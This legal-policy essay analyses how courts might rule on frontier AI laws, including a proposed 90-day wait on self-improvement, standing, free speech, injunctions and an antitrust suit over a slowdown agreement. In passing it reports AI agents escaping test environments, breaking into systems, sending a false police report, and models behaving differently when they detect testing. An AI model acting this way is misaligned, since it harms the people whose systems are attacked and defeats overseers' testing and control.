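Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as useful mainly for filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability also leaves precautions to the companies, which know their systems best. But regulators have a large advantage in dealing with unprecedented risks. If an agency with the legal power to act put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, a reviewing court would mostly check whether it had explained the figure reasonably, whereas a plaintiff would have to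 find an expert who could defend the same figure under cross-examination.

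## How the same tests apply to frontier AI rules

An agency can act on a risk that is too uncertain for a plaintiff to prove in court, but only if a legislature has given it that power. As of December 2026, American laws written to address catastrophic AI risk do little more than require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. Stronger proposals are circulating, and companies, subscribers and campaigners have already gone to court over who may regulate AI or slow it down.

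### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up some safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

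New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that it covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adds that an Illinois law starts in 2027. The New York statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also happen in a listed way, such as the model evading its developer's control. New York can therefore defend the law by arguing that AI could cause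 large accidents, without arguing that it could cause extinction.

Federal officials want to displace such laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can *preempt* (override) a state law. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws and has fought each attempt, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft in June would have preempted state AI laws for three years.

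Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that a federal law without preemption would leave companies with a costly and confusing patchwork of state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Congress has not settled the question. Smith (2026) thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

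No court appears to have ruled yet on whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act is valid. The main fight so far has been over Colorado's 2024 law, which aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado the test case. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined its side, and Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one.

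The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents left their test environments and broke into other systems.

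### A 90-day wait, and who could challenge it

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit is the most unusual of these as law. It would bar a developer from using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

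Suppose Congress sets the wait at 90 days, and a developer finishes a much stronger model on March 1. The company can sell the model to hospitals that day if it passes its other tests, but its own engineers can't use it to help design the next model until May 30.

The developer could sue at once. A company that a law directly restricts has standing if it faces a credible threat of enforcement, even if it hasn't broken the law. The 90 days would end long before a final ruling, and courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, as the Philippine judges eventually did in the eggplant case. American courts make an exception for disputes that end too soon to be fully litigated and are likely to recur between the same parties. A developer that regularly trains new models should qualify.

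A patient hoping for a cure would have much more trouble. Her loss depends on the new model speeding up its successor, the successor finding a drug, and the drug passing its trials in her lifetime. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because their claim relied on a similar chain of events. Even if she had standing, *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007) would be an obstacle. In that case the full D.C. Circuit held that dying patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs that have passed only the first safety trials, and the drug she hopes for does not even exist yet. A safety group that thinks 90 days is too short would also fail, because no judge can order Congress to lengthen the wait.

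If California imposed the wait, the developer could also argue that the rule unconstitutionally burdens commerce in other states. The Supreme Court read this constitutional limit narrowly in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. California can therefore set conditions on models that companies sell to Californians. A rule about what engineers do with their own model in a Texas data centre is harder to defend, because it doesn't involve a sale in California.

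### Whether a wait restricts speech

A language model produces text and code, so the developer would argue that the wait restricts expression. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit held that computer code is speech but applied intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at what the code does. The 90-day rule likewise concerns what engineers do with the model, regardless of its output, and they could still publish and discuss their ideas. A judge might well conclude that the rule doesn't regulate speech at all.

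The developer's best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's restrictions on using prescription records to market drugs, and reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. The developer could argue that the wait singles out one subject, research into AI capabilities. But Vermont had targeted drug marketers because doctors found them persuasive, and the wait is not meant to keep an idea from spreading.

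The milder laws are more exposed to compelled-speech challenges because they require companies to publish information. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could make the same complaint about SB 53, which requires it to publish how it assesses the dangers of its models. The comparison is imperfect because a procedure for stopping a model from helping to build a weapon is closer to an engineering report than to an opinion about what people should read. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend another California law, which xAI had challenged as compelled speech because it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

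### What evidence the government would need

If a law that makes frontier AI developers wait doesn't restrict speech, Congress needs only a conceivable reason for it. If the law does restrict speech and courts apply intermediate scrutiny, Congress would have to draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, as it did for cable television, so it should hold hearings first. Legislators would probably begin with past AI incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits ask a court to halt frontier development, lists several. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

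A developer would answer that these were intrusions and false reports, which do not show a model dangerously improving its successor. Congress would therefore need a reason to think slower self-improvement makes accidents rarer or smaller. One reason is that engineers need time to find a model's faults before they rely on it. Amodei (2026) makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The rules of evidence don't apply to legislators, so they may also consider the second-hand estimates of extinction that the judge in *Musk v. Altman* excluded.

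The government would probably lose under strict scrutiny because it would have to show that a milder measure, such as mandatory testing without a wait, would not work as well, and nobody has tried either for long enough to know. The developer could also argue that the wait applies to American companies but not Chinese ones, much as Scalia noted that California had not restricted cartoons.

The agency's power to lengthen the wait raises a separate problem. Judges would decide for themselves what "significantly greater capabilities" means, though they would mostly defer to the agency's technical judgment about a particular model. If the agency stretched 90 days to two years, the developer would cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic importance. Congress could largely prevent this argument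 by writing a maximum wait into the statute. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports letting the government block dangerous deployments but similarly warns against overly broad regulatory power.

### How lost cures would count

Amodei, who proposed the wait, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so a company fighting the wait could quote him. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a wide range of possible outcomes.

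Suppose AI would eventually save 10 million lives a year, and the wait delays this by four months. About 3.3 million people would then die who would otherwise have been saved. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the wait is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 3.3 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about one in 2,500. Nobody knows whether it would lower the chance by that much, or whether the 10 million figure is right, so reasonable legislators could vote either way.

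A judge would not do this calculation. If the wait doesn't restrict speech, the lost cures hardly matter, because legislators are allowed to make bad trade-offs. If it does, the judge mainly considers how much speech it suppresses. If the developer asked for a preliminary injunction, the judge would consider the cures when weighing the balance of hardships and the public interest, but could call them speculative. The appeals judges in *Sherley* avoided that problem by relying on experiments already under way. A developer would similarly do better to prove present losses, such as idle engineers and unused computers, than to promise cures.

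The developer might also demand compensation, since the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while officials wrote a plan to protect the lake. The Supreme Court held that such a pause did not automatically count as a taking, partly because paying for every delay would push officials to rush their decisions. An AI developer would have a weaker claim, because it could keep selling its model during the wait.

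### Whether a judge would suspend the wait

To get a preliminary injunction, the developer must show that it will probably win and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Irreparable harm is easier to show than usual, because companies generally cannot recover damages from the government for complying with an invalid law, so some appeals courts treat compliance costs as irreparable. The main obstacle is showing that it will probably win, since a mandatory waiting period that doesn't restrict speech would probably survive a legal challenge.

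Brooks's formula also favours leaving the wait in force. Suppose the government has only a 20% chance of winning the case. A judge could not undo any of what the company learns from the stronger model, so that share is 100%, while perhaps 10% of the effects of a few months' wait would be permanent. Since 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 is more than 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the judge should not suspend the wait. But if a foreign rival would use those months to take a lasting lead, the effects of the wait would be permanent too, and the formula would favour suspending it, because 0.2 is less than 0.8. An argument about China could therefore matter more at this stage than one about cures. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

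Judges weighed a predicted danger from an AI company in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly on the grounds that the company might disable or alter its models during a military operation. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures against Anthropic. She found that officials had probably punished the company for its public criticism, and that they had little evidence of any plan to sabotage the models.

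In April the D.C. Circuit, hearing a related challenge under another statute, declined to suspend the label. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but considered this a fairly contained financial loss to one company and weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Lin examined the forecast closely because she suspected retaliation, while the appeals judges compared what each side stood to lose. A wait that applies to every large developer should attract less suspicion than a penalty on a single critic.

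### Stopping a training run without a statute

Suppose there is no wait, and a resident of Ohio asks a federal judge to stop a training run because it might kill everyone. She has the same standing problem as the collider's opponents, and she also cannot point to a law the company is breaking. Without one, she cannot show that she is likely to win, however strong her evidence of danger.

The four nonprofits that sued five developers in November have avoided some of these difficulties by suing in a California state court, which Article III does not bind, under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. In 2024, however, the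 U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar route to standing in federal court.

The remedy is the harder part. The nonprofits want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously researching them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Building a more capable model is legal, unlike breaking into a database. A judge could order the companies to contain their agents, as California's attorney general asks in his suit against OpenAI, without banning more capable models. California judges may also decline such claims if deciding them would mean setting complex economic policy.

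The nonprofits' best evidence is the developers' own statements. Their complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a securities filing in which Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The hearsay rule does not exclude a company's own statement when an opponent uses it against that company, so the plaintiffs have an advantage that Musk lacked when he cited other people's estimates. But Amodei's figure is not automatically evidence against Google, and the judge, who would decide the case without a jury, would want to know how Amodei arrived at it.

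### A challenge in Europe

If the Commission fined OpenAI or restricted one of its models, the company could ask the General Court to annul the decision, and would have standing because the decision named it. A developer that objected to the AI Act itself would normally have to wait for such a decision, because private parties can seldom challenge EU legislation directly. Under the approach in *Pfizer*, the Commission would have to show that the risk of a catastrophe was more than hypothetical, but not that a catastrophe was likely. The developer would argue that the measure was disproportionate and violated its freedom to conduct a business.

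The reported investigations may depend on the narrower question of whether the Act covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts those tests, The Next Web reported in October. But the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could say that the agents brought the test into the real world by attacking real systems, while the companies would answer that they never meant to test anything there. Neither side needs to predict a disaster to win this dispute over wording.

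A 90-day wait would fit badly into the AI Act. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it has no clear power over how engineers in San Francisco use the model to build the next one. To have a restriction suspended while its case is pending, a company must show urgency, and European judges rarely accept financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival.

### An agreement to slow down

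On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.

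The subscribers must first show an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), parallel conduct by rivals is not enough, and several executives praising the same essay may be no more than parallel conduct. The subscribers' best quotation comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting work. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait voluntary and unilateral, and a company may slow itself down without breaking antitrust law.

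The harm to subscribers was also mostly a forecast. Six days after the essay, they had the same products as before, and their loss was that improvements would arrive later than they would have under competition. If a court finds that the companies made an agreement, however, they may be unable to justify even a small loss by pointing to the safety benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already chosen competition and a court could not decide that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would face less legal risk if they cooperated on better tests, which improve their products, than if they cooperated on a slower pace.

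The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and the First Amendment protects such lobbying. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements governed safety. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the three state laws urged the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe, but the letter would not protect an agreement among them. An agreement is immune from antitrust law only if a state adopts a clear policy and actively supervises it. If Congress imposed the 90-day wait, the companies could obey it without conspiring, although subscribers would lose the same improvements.

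### How far the analogies hold

Lawyers will compare frontier AI with whichever earlier technology best supports their client's case. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it with cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Aeroplanes and drugs need official approval before sale, which supports testing AI models before release. But some AI models can tell that they are being tested and, unlike drugs, may behave differently because of it, so a good result may be weaker evidence of how they behave outside the test.

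| Earlier technology | What carries over to AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Video recorders | An industry predicted ruin from a popular product | The studios feared lost money, which damages could repay |
| Frost bacteria | Nobody can recall something that has spread | A developer can switch off a model on its own servers |
| Leaded petrol | A regulator acted before it had proof | Scientists could measure lead in people's blood |
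| Nuclear power | A rare accident could exceed any insurance | A reactor does not help design the next reactor |
| The internet in 1996 | Legislators acted early on a fast-growing medium | The feared harm came from what people said |

Irreversibility is the difference that courts can handle most easily, because irreparable harm is already part of the test for an injunction. A developer can withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers, but once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), it cannot take back the copies. A judge could therefore reasonably be stricter about publishing weights than about selling access.

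The speed of AI development is harder for courts to accommodate. A judge can expedite a hearing but can't make the relevant facts emerge sooner, and evidence about one model may be out of date by trial. Developers' warnings and recorded incidents can help a plaintiff prove that a danger was foreseeable, and the incidents can also establish standing where a prediction alone would not. Under *E.M.D. Sales*, the standard of proof in ordinary civil cases remains preponderance of the evidence.

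### Restraint and caution

The argument for judicial restraint is strongest when no legislature has acted. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people asked the courts to make the federal government phase out fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit accepted their evidence that climate change poses a severe danger but dismissed the case by two votes to one, because no court could design and supervise such a plan. An order to stop AI development would have the same problem. It would also have a worse one, because it would bind five American companies but none of their foreign rivals. The judge would also have to decide when development could resume. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take a slowdown of many years and probably an international agreement, which no trial judge can arrange.

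The case for caution starts with Judge Josephine Staton's dissent in *Juliana*. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences as an asteroid approached, and argued that courts could at least order the government to start addressing the danger. Courts ordinarily leave dangers to legislators because voters can correct a mistake later, but that reason does not apply to a mistake that causes extinction. Frontier developers are also unusual defendants, because their own leaders say they are moving too fast and ask the government to slow them all down. A temporary order against specific unlawful conduct, such as running agents without adequate containment, would do the public little harm if the fears proved wrong.

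If Congress enacted a 90-day wait, judicial restraint and caution would both be reasons to uphold it. A judge would be respecting the legislators' forecast and keeping a safeguard against an irreversible harm. The two principles conflict when campaigners ask a judge to impose the same wait without a statute. Caution is a reasonable ground for containing agents that have already broken into other people's systems, but a judge who set a pace for the whole industry would be writing the law that Congress has not passed.
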